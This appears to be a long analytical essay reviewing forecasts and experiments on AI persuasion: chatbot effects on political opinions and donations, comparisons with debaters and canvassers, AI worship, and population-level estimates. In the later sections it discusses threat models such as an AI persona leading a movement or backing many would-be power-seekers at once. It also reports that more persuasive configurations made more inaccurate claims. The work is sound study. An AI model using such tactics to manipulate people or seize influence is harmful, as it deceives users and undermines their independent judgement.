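Nobody seems to have published an attempt to run any of Barnes's three tests, so any judgement about current products is rough. The assistant bot looks closest. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the economist Tyler Cowen that users had consistently named ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company, even when it made many more mistakes. In the same interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Cowen, 2025), Cowen described a trip through France and Spain on which he found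 almost every hotel and meal through GPT-5. He couldn't have known beforehand whether the advice was good, so this is the sort of reliance Barnes had in mind.

But Altman sells ChatGPT, and its users chose to use it. He also told Cowen that people still trust other people far more than AI, "even if they shouldn't". Some users probably have the relationship with ChatGPT that Barnes described, but her test requires half of an unselected group to have it, and nobody has shown that they would.

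Companion products have several of the features in Barnes's definition, including tailored personas and users who keep coming back, but no one seems to have shown that a companion affects its user's opinions as much as a charismatic partner would. Her definition also requires that whoever controls the persona can choose its opinions. In experiments, models argue for whatever position researchers assign them, but if Collier is right, it is harder to give a model a lasting political slant that doesn't look clumsy. As for highly competent persuasion, there is no good evidence that any current product could make half of all forewarned strangers trust it above other sources for days.

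The other half of each forecast is about planning on the scale of a chief executive's job. In October 2025 Altman expected AI to be mostly running a division of OpenAI within a few years, which implies that it couldn't yet. If assistants already met Barnes's definition by then, and planning AI took at least another year, the event she gave a 30% chance has happened. Her figure for the assistant bot now looks too low, but it is too early to judge the other two.

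A commenter on her essay thought even the two moderate tests were more extreme than anything likely in the following five years, and worried more about a mundane future without exciting chatbots, in which AI made censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective by 2026. The commenter may turn out to be right about the tests, but chatbots became very popular, and a doubling of propaganda's effect is as hard to detect as anything in Kokotajlo's story.

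### Half a million worshippers

In March 2023, Neil McArthur, a philosopher at the University of Manitoba, predicted in *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion* that people would begin to worship AI "very soon" and thought this inevitable. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had sent a *New York Times* reporter messages declaring its love and urging him to leave his wife.

McArthur argued that chatbots inspire awe and have many of the qualities people associate with gods and prophets. Their knowledge seems limitless, they create things almost instantly, they never suffer hunger or pain, they offer guidance to anyone who asks, and they don't die. Because they have learned from religious texts in which prophets recruit followers, they might also ask for worship. McArthur doubted that safety rules would prevent this. When he asked ChatGPT theological questions, it said it had no personal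 beliefs, but it readily wrote a play about a prophet with a new theology when he asked for one.

He expected these religions to have no hierarchy. In an ordinary church, priests pass on what a few people claim to have heard from God, but anyone with a phone can talk to a chatbot. "Everyone will be a prophet," he wrote. Different chatbots would give different answers, and the same chatbot might contradict itself, so followers would argue online about which AI was divine and which of its statements counted as doctrine. People who were good at interpreting the answers would have the most influence.

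McArthur said that the size of such religions was very difficult to estimate, but he offered an illustration. If a billion people use chatbots and 0.05% of them come to worship one, that would be 500,000 people, which is about his figure for the number of Scientologists. He had no evidence for the 0.05%. It is the share that produces a religion the size of Scientology, and a different share would give a very different size.

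| Share of a billion users who worship an AI | Worshippers |
|---|---|
| 0.0005% | 5,000 |
| 0.005% | 50,000 |
| 0.05% (McArthur's assumption) | 500,000 |
| 0.5% | 5,000,000 |
| 14% | 140,000,000 |

The last row uses another of McArthur's comparisons, a poll that classed 14% of Americans as believers in QAnon, an online conspiracy movement, because they agreed with its three main claims. Agreeing with statements in a poll takes much less commitment than worship, so the 14% probably shouldn't count as an estimate of anything here. But that figure is 280 times the share he used for his Scientology comparison, so the comparisons do little to narrow the range of estimates.

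McArthur's figure of a billion users was the safer part of his calculation, and it has held up reasonably well. Some people do revere chatbots, but their share of users is still unknown because there seems to be no reliable count of them. He also gave no deadline beyond "very soon". He was right if a handful of worshippers is enough, but nobody can tell whether he was right about a movement the size of Scientology.

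His forecast about structure matters more for the question of leadership. If every follower receives a private revelation and the revelations conflict, a large religion could be devoted to AI without any AI being able to direct it. Wren got three hundred people to one meeting by giving them compatible instructions. A million followers with conflicting revelations would struggle to coordinate in that way. McArthur did see one way around this, because private companies own the AIs that people would worship. A company could use its chatbot to persuade believers to buy its products, lobby for laws it favoured or vote for its preferred candidates. The believers would then act together, but the company would be leading them, not the AI.

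### Persuasion before general intelligence

In October 2023 Altman posted that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which had 3.7 million views. Fox News (2023) reported the following week that he hadn't explained what outcomes he meant.

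Altman also predicted an order of events, but unlike Barnes, he didn't define either ability or say how long "well before" was. Whether his prediction came true depends on how one defines these terms. If superhuman persuasion means beating elite debaters in a text conversation, AI achieved it before any system was clearly superhuman in general. AI hasn't met the stricter standard of also beating specially coached debaters while limited to human typing speed and message length.

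Altman may have come to worry more about accidental persuasion by AI. According to the summary of his 2025 conversation with Cowen, it concerned him more than an intentional takeover.

### Which kinds of claim held up?

The forecasters were most accurate when a prediction depended mainly on the technology improving and people finding it useful. Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots would have hundreds of millions of users and that developers would get better results by letting models work longer before answering. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be once a technology existed.

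His propaganda forecast depended on four steps. Models had to become good enough to write propaganda, somebody had to deploy them on a large scale, the propaganda had to change opinions for longer than a few weeks, and people had to sort themselves into separate territories as a result. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four happening is about 24%. The first step clearly happened and the last one didn't. The forecast's failure is weak evidence that AI can't persuade people, because it could have failed at any step after the first.

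Some forecasts were too early and others too late. Kokotajlo expected new chip factories too early, but he expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024 and they came in 2022. He also expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025. An AI called Cicero did so in 2022, though he recalls that it played that well only because its opponents didn't know it was an AI. An AI persona that discloses that it is an AI might also do less well.

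There are too few forecasts to support a firm rule, and they come from a small circle. Kokotajlo and Barnes both thanked the researcher Richard Ngo for help with their essays. People also had more reason to grade Kokotajlo's story because so much of it had come true, and less accurate stories from 2021 probably went ungraded.

None of these forecasts describes an autonomous persona that builds and runs a movement. The closest is Barnes's central scenario for ten years ahead (about 2031), in which people with technical skill or money, rather than AIs, start cults using AI models they have tuned. The founders include televangelists whose followers talk to an AI version of them, and sellers of pseudoscientific cures. In this scenario, about 1% of people have given money to one of these cults or regularly chat with an AI that promotes one, twenty times the share McArthur assumed.

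## How well do current systems persuade in a single conversation?

In the largest experiments so far, a text conversation of about nine minutes with an AI moved people's opinions by an average of nine points on a 100-point scale. But the participants had signed up and were paid. The same AI would probably have a far smaller effect on a whole electorate, because most voters would never start the conversation.

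### The largest experiment

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked by text with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statement again. The model argued for an assigned side of one of 707 issues, such as housing affordability or public-sector strikes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

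Participants earned a fixed fee if they stayed for two exchanges, and they could continue for up to ten. They joined for the money, but the fee doesn't explain why they stayed for seven exchanges on average.

The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement. When the researchers asked participants for their views again a month after the first of the three experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

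The researchers also varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant, to estimate how much each mattered.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, apparently of the same size | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.32 |
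| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on examples of successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The estimate for computing power pools every model. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same further training, a tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, it added 0.32 points, with a margin of error from −1.18 to 1.85, so more computing power may not have helped at all. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, although outside estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 used roughly five times as much computing power as GPT-4o and Grok-3 roughly twelve times as much.

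The difference probably comes from post-training, the later phase in which developers shape how a model responds to people. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, and nothing suggests it was trying to make the model more politically persuasive.

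Hackenburg's team also tried training for persuasion, using 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the reward model selected one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a small group without access to a leading company's systems could build something similar. The method helped commercial models much less, perhaps because their draft replies were too alike for the choice to matter.

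The researchers gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and exchanges personal experiences.

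Personal data made the models little more persuasive. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and others also drew on details such as age and party, but no method added more than one point. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), found no reliable advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to each reader. These results concern facts supplied beforehand, though. A chatbot can still respond to a person's objections, and the experiments didn't test the effect of removing that ability.

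The evidence is less clear on whether the back-and-forth itself helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But in the Levers experiments, conversations with both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were more persuasive than a written message. The Levers result deserves more weight because those experiments had enough participants to have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference.

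### What does each tenfold increase in size add?

Written messages are less persuasive than conversations, but they make it easier to see how persuasion changes with a model's size. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which AI-written messages shifted attitudes even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) compares 24 models, using 25,982 American adults and 720 messages of 150 to 250 words on ten issues.

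A message from a model of average size, measured in parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), moved opinion by 5.77 points. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, which is about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters and about 0.9 for each doubling.

On this curve, going from one billion to ten billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and going from ten billion to a hundred billion adds another 2.9. The second step takes ninety billion extra parameters instead of nine billion, so each one adds about a tenth as much. Returns diminish in this sense, but the curve has no ceiling.

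The team had committed to a logarithmic curve before collecting the data. They later tried other shapes, and the best-fitting curve flattens sooner than the logarithmic one. The two curves give quite different predictions for very large models.

| Increase in parameters | Added effect on the logarithmic curve | Added effect on the best-fitting curve |
|---|---|---|
| From 300 billion to 3 trillion | 2.9 points | Less than 1 point |
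| From 300 billion to 30 trillion | 5.8 points | 1.25 points |

The flattening may have occurred because large models had little left to improve on. The researchers scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Models with low scores persuaded hardly anyone, larger models scored better, and the largest already had perfect scores. When the researchers adjusted for this score, the advantage of size shrank. They caution that their experiment can't show this was the cause, but a limit like this would explain why models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the best available.

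Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues were more confident about the shape of the curve in the 2024 preprint of the same study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. They put the ceiling for such messages at about 12 points, but noted that it could be higher for models trained to persuade, and they hadn't trained any of theirs to do so. The later conversation experiments support this caveat, since the choice of post-training mattered more there than a large increase in scale.

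The 2.9 points and the 1.59 points for conversations can't be compared directly, because the first is for ten times as many parameters and the second is for ten times as much computing power, which also depends on the amount of training text. Neither curve covers models with a new kind of training or people who talk to the same AI every day.

### More claims, and more false ones

The instruction to use facts worked partly because it led models to make many more claims. The March 2025 GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than ten without it. Across the eight instructions in the Levers experiments, the persuasive effect was about 0.3 points larger for each extra claim.

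The researchers checked 466,769 claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. However, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When models were instructed to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The share was also about 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older version, which was less persuasive.

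This could mean that false claims persuade better, or that a model trying to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of true ones. To test the first possibility, the researchers told one large model to make up information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the conditions provides better evidence. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones added to persuasion.

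Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, nearly 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

A fact-check also misses some forms of deception. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author of the study, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission." For example, Wren's claim about rising rents would pass a fact-check because it is true, even though it is selective.

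### Debate champions and professional canvassers

If AI is persuasive because it writes so much, it should have an advantage over people, who can't type as fast. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers.

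The debaters could choose their issues and research them in advance, had about an hour and a half of practice, and competed for bonuses of £1,000. In a second experiment, they had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at important moments, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it. No human in the debating experiments did better than the AI's average of 13.9 points. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers, and their effect was 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points lower than the AI's.

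The debaters took about a minute and a half to send a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost 4.2 points. The number of claims accounted for most of the difference between human and AI persuaders, so the AI doesn't seem to have had a subtler psychological skill that the debaters lacked. Even with these limits, the AI matched coached debaters, and an operator could run thousands of copies of it.

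This advantage may not carry over fully to speech. Someone can skim 294 words in a minute or so, but reading them aloud takes about two. Participants in these experiments also couldn't see or hear the canvassers, as they would on a doorstep.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group discussed something unrelated.

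Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded slightly more people to give, but it mostly persuaded donors to give more. Donors in the AI group gave about 13 pence more on average than donors in the canvassers' group. Because donors gave up real money, this is better evidence about behaviour than an opinion scale. But the amounts were very small, and people had received the money only minutes earlier. Persuading them to make a monthly payment from their own bank account would be much harder.

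In September 2026 the team contacted everyone again and gave the people from the donation experiment another £1. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation, about four and a half months after the conversation. The effects on opinions had faded almost as much. The AI's was down to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They hadn't planned this follow-up in advance, and only some participants replied. But the AI's small remaining effect after so many months makes it less likely that people had just given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

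### Voters in real elections

People may be harder to move on a presidential candidate than on a policy they rarely think about. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Rand and his colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates, and told them beforehand that it was an AI.

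The American experiment had 2,306 participants, and the median conversation took about six minutes. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly four points towards her on a 100-point scale when it talked about policy. The chatbot for Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards him. *Voters can be rapidly swayed by AI chatbots* (2025) gives a lower figure for Trump's chatbot, 1.51 points. It also reports shifts of about ten points among opposition voters in the experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles.

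The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. About one in 25 American participants switched to the candidate the chatbot argued for, as did one in ten Canadians and Poles. In *AI chatbots can influence voters* (AFP, 2025), Rand said that about a third of the effect on Americans remained after a month. He added that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes", and nobody checked how the participants actually voted.

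These effects are large compared with those of political advertising. Myers and Rosenbluth report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that a conversation was roughly four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent American presidential elections. But the advertisements' effects were measured in other experiments, with different participants and questions.

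*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with human-made videos in the same experiments and found no advantage for AI. In the first experiment, 5,198 people either watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, talked to a chatbot that argued for the same policy, or watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points and the teacher by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196. In the second experiment, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as a newer chatbot on three issues.

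The amount of text might explain part of the disagreement. Chen's chatbots wrote a median of 258 words per conversation in the first experiment and 281 in the second. The AI that beat the debaters averaged more than that per message. Chen's chatbots also had instructions to listen, show compassion and build rapport, much like the deep canvassing that did poorly in the British experiments.

Newer models seem to compare better with advertisements than older ones did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two survey experiments in which seven leading models, taken together, shifted attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. The models were much more persuasive when arguing for the policies tested, which was the Democratic position, than when arguing against them. The chatbots for Harris were also more persuasive than those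 for Trump, so an average over both sides can hide a difference in how well AI persuades for each side.

### Voice, neutral chatbots and suspicion

Experiments from the second half of 2026 have begun to cover situations closer to everyday use. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people talked aloud with an AI over several turns and rated an issue from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). An AI that argued for "not far enough" moved opinion by 0.96 points in that direction, about a tenth of the scale. One that argued for "too far" moved it by 0.38 points in the other direction. AI can therefore also persuade people by voice, although the experiment didn't compare voice with text.

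More surprisingly, an AI that wasn't told to take a side also moved people towards "not far enough", by 0.37. The model may have had a slight slant, or people may have changed their minds while thinking the issue through. Either way, a chatbot can influence opinion even if its operator doesn't intend it to.

Many people now start political conversations with chatbots themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him it shouldn't manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, and offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, who studies AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might still select information that reinforces a voter's existing views. Such a voter would become more confident without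 learning much. Most persuasion experiments wouldn't detect this, because they measure movement towards a position the researchers picked.

People's view of a chatbot can also make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT had three exchanges with each participant to try to talk them out of a misconception about economics, and it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Knowing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't seem to have this effect, since Chen's team had half of their chatbots claim to be human and found no significant difference. An openly partisan persona might therefore persuade opponents less than the experiments with neutral-looking chatbots suggest.

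### From the laboratory to a population

An experiment measures what happens to people who have the conversation. Chen and colleagues point out that a campaign first has to get voters to receive its message, and only then can they accept it. A rough estimate of the effect on a population therefore multiplies four numbers:

average shift = share who start × share who finish × effect on those who finish × share of the effect that remains

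Campaigns in the 2026 American midterms provide some evidence of how often texts from an AI lead to conversations. According to CBS News, Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, had an AI system text voters, and about 400 of its 23,000 texts (1.7%) led to a conversation. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, reported over 35,000 conversations from more than three million texts (about 1.2%). A partner at the firm says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour, but his firm sells the service, and people who text occasionally over an hour aren't paying attention the whole time. He also says the firm trained its AI to use deep canvassing, which made models less persuasive in the British experiments.

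Suppose Wren's operator texts a million voters about a rent cap and 1.7% reply, starting 17,000 conversations. Suppose also that half of those people stay as long as participants did in the laboratory, which is a guess, and that the others aren't affected. The average effect of 9.4 points then applies to 8,500 people. Average opinion across the million moves by 0.017 × 0.5 × 9.4 ≈ 0.08 points. A month later, with 40% of the effect left, the shift is 0.03 points.

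The next table compares this with an AI that is twice as persuasive and with a chatbot that voters open themselves. NPR cites survey figures implying that about a fifth of American adults use chatbots to look for information, so the last row assumes that 20% of voters start a conversation about the rent cap and 80% of those finish it. It also assumes that the chatbot always argues for the cap, though there is no evidence that any popular chatbot does this.

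| Scenario | Start | Finish | Effect on those who finish | Average shift at once | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 1.7% | 50% | 9.4 points | 0.08 points | 0.03 points |
| Text messages from an AI twice as persuasive | 1.7% | 50% | 18.8 points | 0.16 points | 0.06 points |
| A chatbot that voters open themselves | 20% | 80% | 9.4 points | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |

Changing who starts the conversation multiplies the effect by nearly twenty, while doubling the AI's persuasiveness only doubles an effect that is very small. A shift of 0.6 points could decide a close vote.

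The same calculation works for candidates. If one in 25 of the 8,500 people switched, as in the American experiment, the texts would change about 340 voting intentions, and perhaps 110 of them would stay changed for a month. In an electorate of a million, a lead of one percentage point is 10,000 votes if everyone turns out. Texting could still be worth paying for. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 using ordinary campaign methods, but they found the ordinary methods much easier to scale.

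These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The people who answer a political text probably differ from paid survey participants. If most of them already support the cause, the chatbot will have few opinions to change, though it might get more of them to act. The landlords' association could also run a chatbot, and the two effects would partly cancel. The estimates could also be too low because people who leave early may still be influenced a little. A campaign could measure the effect with a randomised test, but the reply rates and anecdotes firms have given reporters don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

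A persona with a following has already partly solved the problem of exposure. If all of Wren's forty thousand subscribers lived in this city and each finished one conversation, the average shift would be nearly 0.4 points, almost five times as much as texting a million strangers achieved. Wren could also talk to them again the following week, but nearly all of these experiments measured a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that future research test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

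## Could an AI become far more persuasive than any human?

AI models are already more persuasive than experts in text conversations, but mostly because they write faster, and writing faster still may not make them much more persuasive. An AI could still end up with far more influence than any salesman if people had come to trust it after months of good advice.

### Did evolution leave any easy tricks?

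Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* gives an evolutionary reason to expect people to resist changing their actions in important ways after a short interaction with somebody they have no reason to trust. Ancestors who gave their food to any stranger who spoke well would have left few descendants. This argument doesn't cover unimportant matters, long relationships or trusted sources.

The experiments so far are consistent with this. Someone who changes their mind about a government policy during a survey risks almost nothing, and the donation experiment put only £1 at stake, so neither experiment shows that an AI could persuade strangers to hand over their savings.

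Evolution may also have made humans good persuaders. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about how an AI might gain power, argued that persuasion, unlike mathematics, has long helped people reproduce, so AI should surpass humans at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion. The commenter had doubts, though, because language models had already written persuasive comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Another reader replied that r/changemyview users expect well-researched arguments, so success there is weak evidence of the skills of a cult leader like Charles Manson.

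The weakness of the evolutionary argument is that people's defences developed against other people. A long, thoughtful reply takes a human effort, so people can reasonably treat it as a sign that the writer cares. A chatbot can produce the same reply in a second. It can therefore show some of the usual signs of goodwill without the effort that made them informative, which is a reason to expect some gains in persuasiveness, but not unlimited ones.

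Barnes also points out that brain damage and drugs can convince people of strange things, for example that impostors have replaced their family. It seems much harder to make someone believe a particular thing you have chosen. She speculates that beliefs about whom to trust may be easier to manipulate, which might be part of how cults work.

### How much can words carry?

Sceptics think an AI limited to text or speech is like a superhuman chess program playing with only half its pieces, which would lose even to a mediocre player. The AI knows only what the listener reveals, and it can't give them a job or a lift home.

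The experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down supports this argument. At full speed, the AI made about three times as many checkable claims as it did when slowed, and it gained about four points in persuasion. Across all the conditions, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling the number again, from 37 per conversation to about 114, might add another four points or so. At the same density of claims, that would take nearly 6,000 words, or about 25 minutes of reading, which few strangers would tolerate. To become far more persuasive in a single conversation, AI will probably have to choose its words better, since at equal length it only tied with the coached debaters.

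An AI might be more persuasive through video than through text. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a co-author's personal views on a scenario of very rapid AI progress, describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that speaks through the most attractive face its listener has ever seen. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which skilled, non-judgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. These studies didn't test an avatar designed for a single viewer.

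Readers of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also objected that persuasion involves more than words. Manson used drugs and power games, and a threat from a large, frightening man has a different effect from the same threat on a screen. One reply was that an AI could persuade a charismatic person to help. That would get around the limits of communicating through a screen, but the AI would then depend on someone whose plans might differ from its own.

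### Does it matter that people know it is a machine?

The forum poster whose scale appears in an earlier section says his mother can get him to send her flowers on Mother's Day, but a chatbot can't. He knows the chatbot is a machine, and he can close his laptop if it berates him. If he forgets the flowers, his mother will be sad the next time they meet.

Experiments mostly contradict one of the two claims in this example, that people discount arguments from a machine. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Almost 95% of the participants who saw a label saying that an AI or a human wrote the message believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far they changed their minds.

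*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points among people who talked to an unlabelled chatbot and by 13.1 points among people whose chatbot was labelled as AI. Nearly everyone remembered the label. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, though a smaller effect is possible.

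However, the same study found that disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. People seem to be more wary of being persuaded than of talking to an AI. Wren might therefore lose little persuasiveness by admitting that it is an AI, but some by admitting that it wants to win people over to a rent cap, which it could hardly hide while leading a movement for one.

The other claim is that people feel no obligation to a machine. Experiments between strangers can't test this properly, because the participants don't owe the human persuaders anything either. Someone who has talked to an AI companion every night for a year may find it harder to end the conversation than those participants would.

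### Were the great persuaders just lucky?

Few famous leaders succeeded twice in very different settings. Steve Jobs was known for making people believe almost anything, but this had no large effects beyond selling computers and phones. Selb and Munzert found that Hitler's campaign appearances made little difference to how nearby voters behaved. If leaders mostly succeed because the time is right, an AI with the same gifts would usually fail, as most gifted humans do.

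*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before they carried them out. Such open and calculated ambition is rare in general but much more common among dictators, so it probably helped them. That doesn't show that an ambitious person is likely to succeed. To estimate the odds, historians would also have to count the people with similar ambitions who died in obscurity.

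The post's better reply is that an AI could support many ambitious people at once and then concentrate on those who made progress. If each of a hundred people had an independent 1% chance of taking power, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But their chances wouldn't be independent, since a decade of peace and prosperity could ruin everyone's chances. The AI would also have to keep a hundred conspirators quiet.

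Luck can explain why so few people succeed, but that doesn't mean the best of them were as persuasive as anyone could be. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats charisma as an ordinary skill that some people learn faster than others. Its distribution looks like a bell curve, with someone like Bill Clinton at the far end, as Usain Bolt is in running. If the limit on running speed were near Bolt's pace, many good runners would be bunched just below it. Bolt stands out, so the limit is probably much higher, and the paper draws the same conclusion about charisma.

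Hackenburg's experiments allow a rough check, and they found bunching in persuasiveness. After allowing for chance, the standard deviation among people in the same group was only about 0.7 points. Nobody stood out, even though four of the debaters had been world champions. The slowed-down AI also tied with the coached debaters, as one would expect if they were all close to a limit.

But the AI did much better at full speed, so typing speed seems to have been the constraint, and listeners could be moved further. The bunching was also observed in short text conversations between strangers. Nobody like Clinton took part, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The bell-curve argument is a decent reason to doubt that the best humans are at the limit of persuasion, but it can't show how far away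 that limit is.

### Practice, tailoring and time

A professional canvasser may have ten thousand conversations in a career. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of weekly users has that many in about a minute, so its developer has far more conversations to learn from.

*What parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs persuasion* argues that ordinary training already makes use of this. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. People sometimes mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one, so training on their choices favours persuasive answers. But people also choose answers that agree with them. Barnes expected careless training on customer feedback to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions. Such a system might become very popular without being able to change anyone's mind.

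To train an AI to persuade, a developer needs to know whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion* suggests affiliate marketing, where a company earns a commission on each sale and so learns which conversations worked. Simulated customers would be cheaper, but the AI might learn to exploit quirks that real people don't have. In the British experiments, training on about 56,000 conversations helped a weak model considerably and strong models only a little. A company could collect thousands of times more data, but nobody outside such companies knows how much that would help.

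An AI might also become much more persuasive by tailoring its messages to each person. In the experiments, using personal details added less than a point, and some sceptics suspect that people fall into perhaps a hundred types, which advertisers can already target well enough. But a year of someone's private conversations reveals much more about them than a form listing their age and party.

An AI could also change its whole manner to suit each person. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that people who are immune to Steve Jobs would fall for somebody else, perhaps a favourite writer who seems to think clearly. Suppose each of ten styles of persuasion works on 20% of people. If susceptibility to each style is independent, 89% of people will fall for at least one. If the same 20% fall for all ten, the AI gains nothing by switching. Researchers could test which is closer to the truth by trying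 several styles on the same people, on different issues.

Tailoring messages is risky for anyone who wants to lead a group, because followers talk to each other. If Wren privately promised tenants a rent cap and small landlords an exemption from it, someone would soon post screenshots of both promises.

The third advantage is time. Barnes thinks friends and partners probably influence people much more than campaigns do, although good data are scarce. An AI companion that talks to someone for an hour a day spends 365 hours with them in a year, compared with 14 minutes in a typical experiment. It can also renew any effect before it fades. Of the three advantages, this one requires the least improvement in AI.

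### Trusted for being right

Suppose a tenant receives a message advising her not to sign her new lease because of a clause about repairs. If she would follow the same advice from a stranger, the message was persuasive. If she follows it only because it came from Wren, an AI that has answered her last thirty questions correctly, she is deferring to Wren's competence. Both are persuasion in the broad sense, but only the first depends on skill at persuading.

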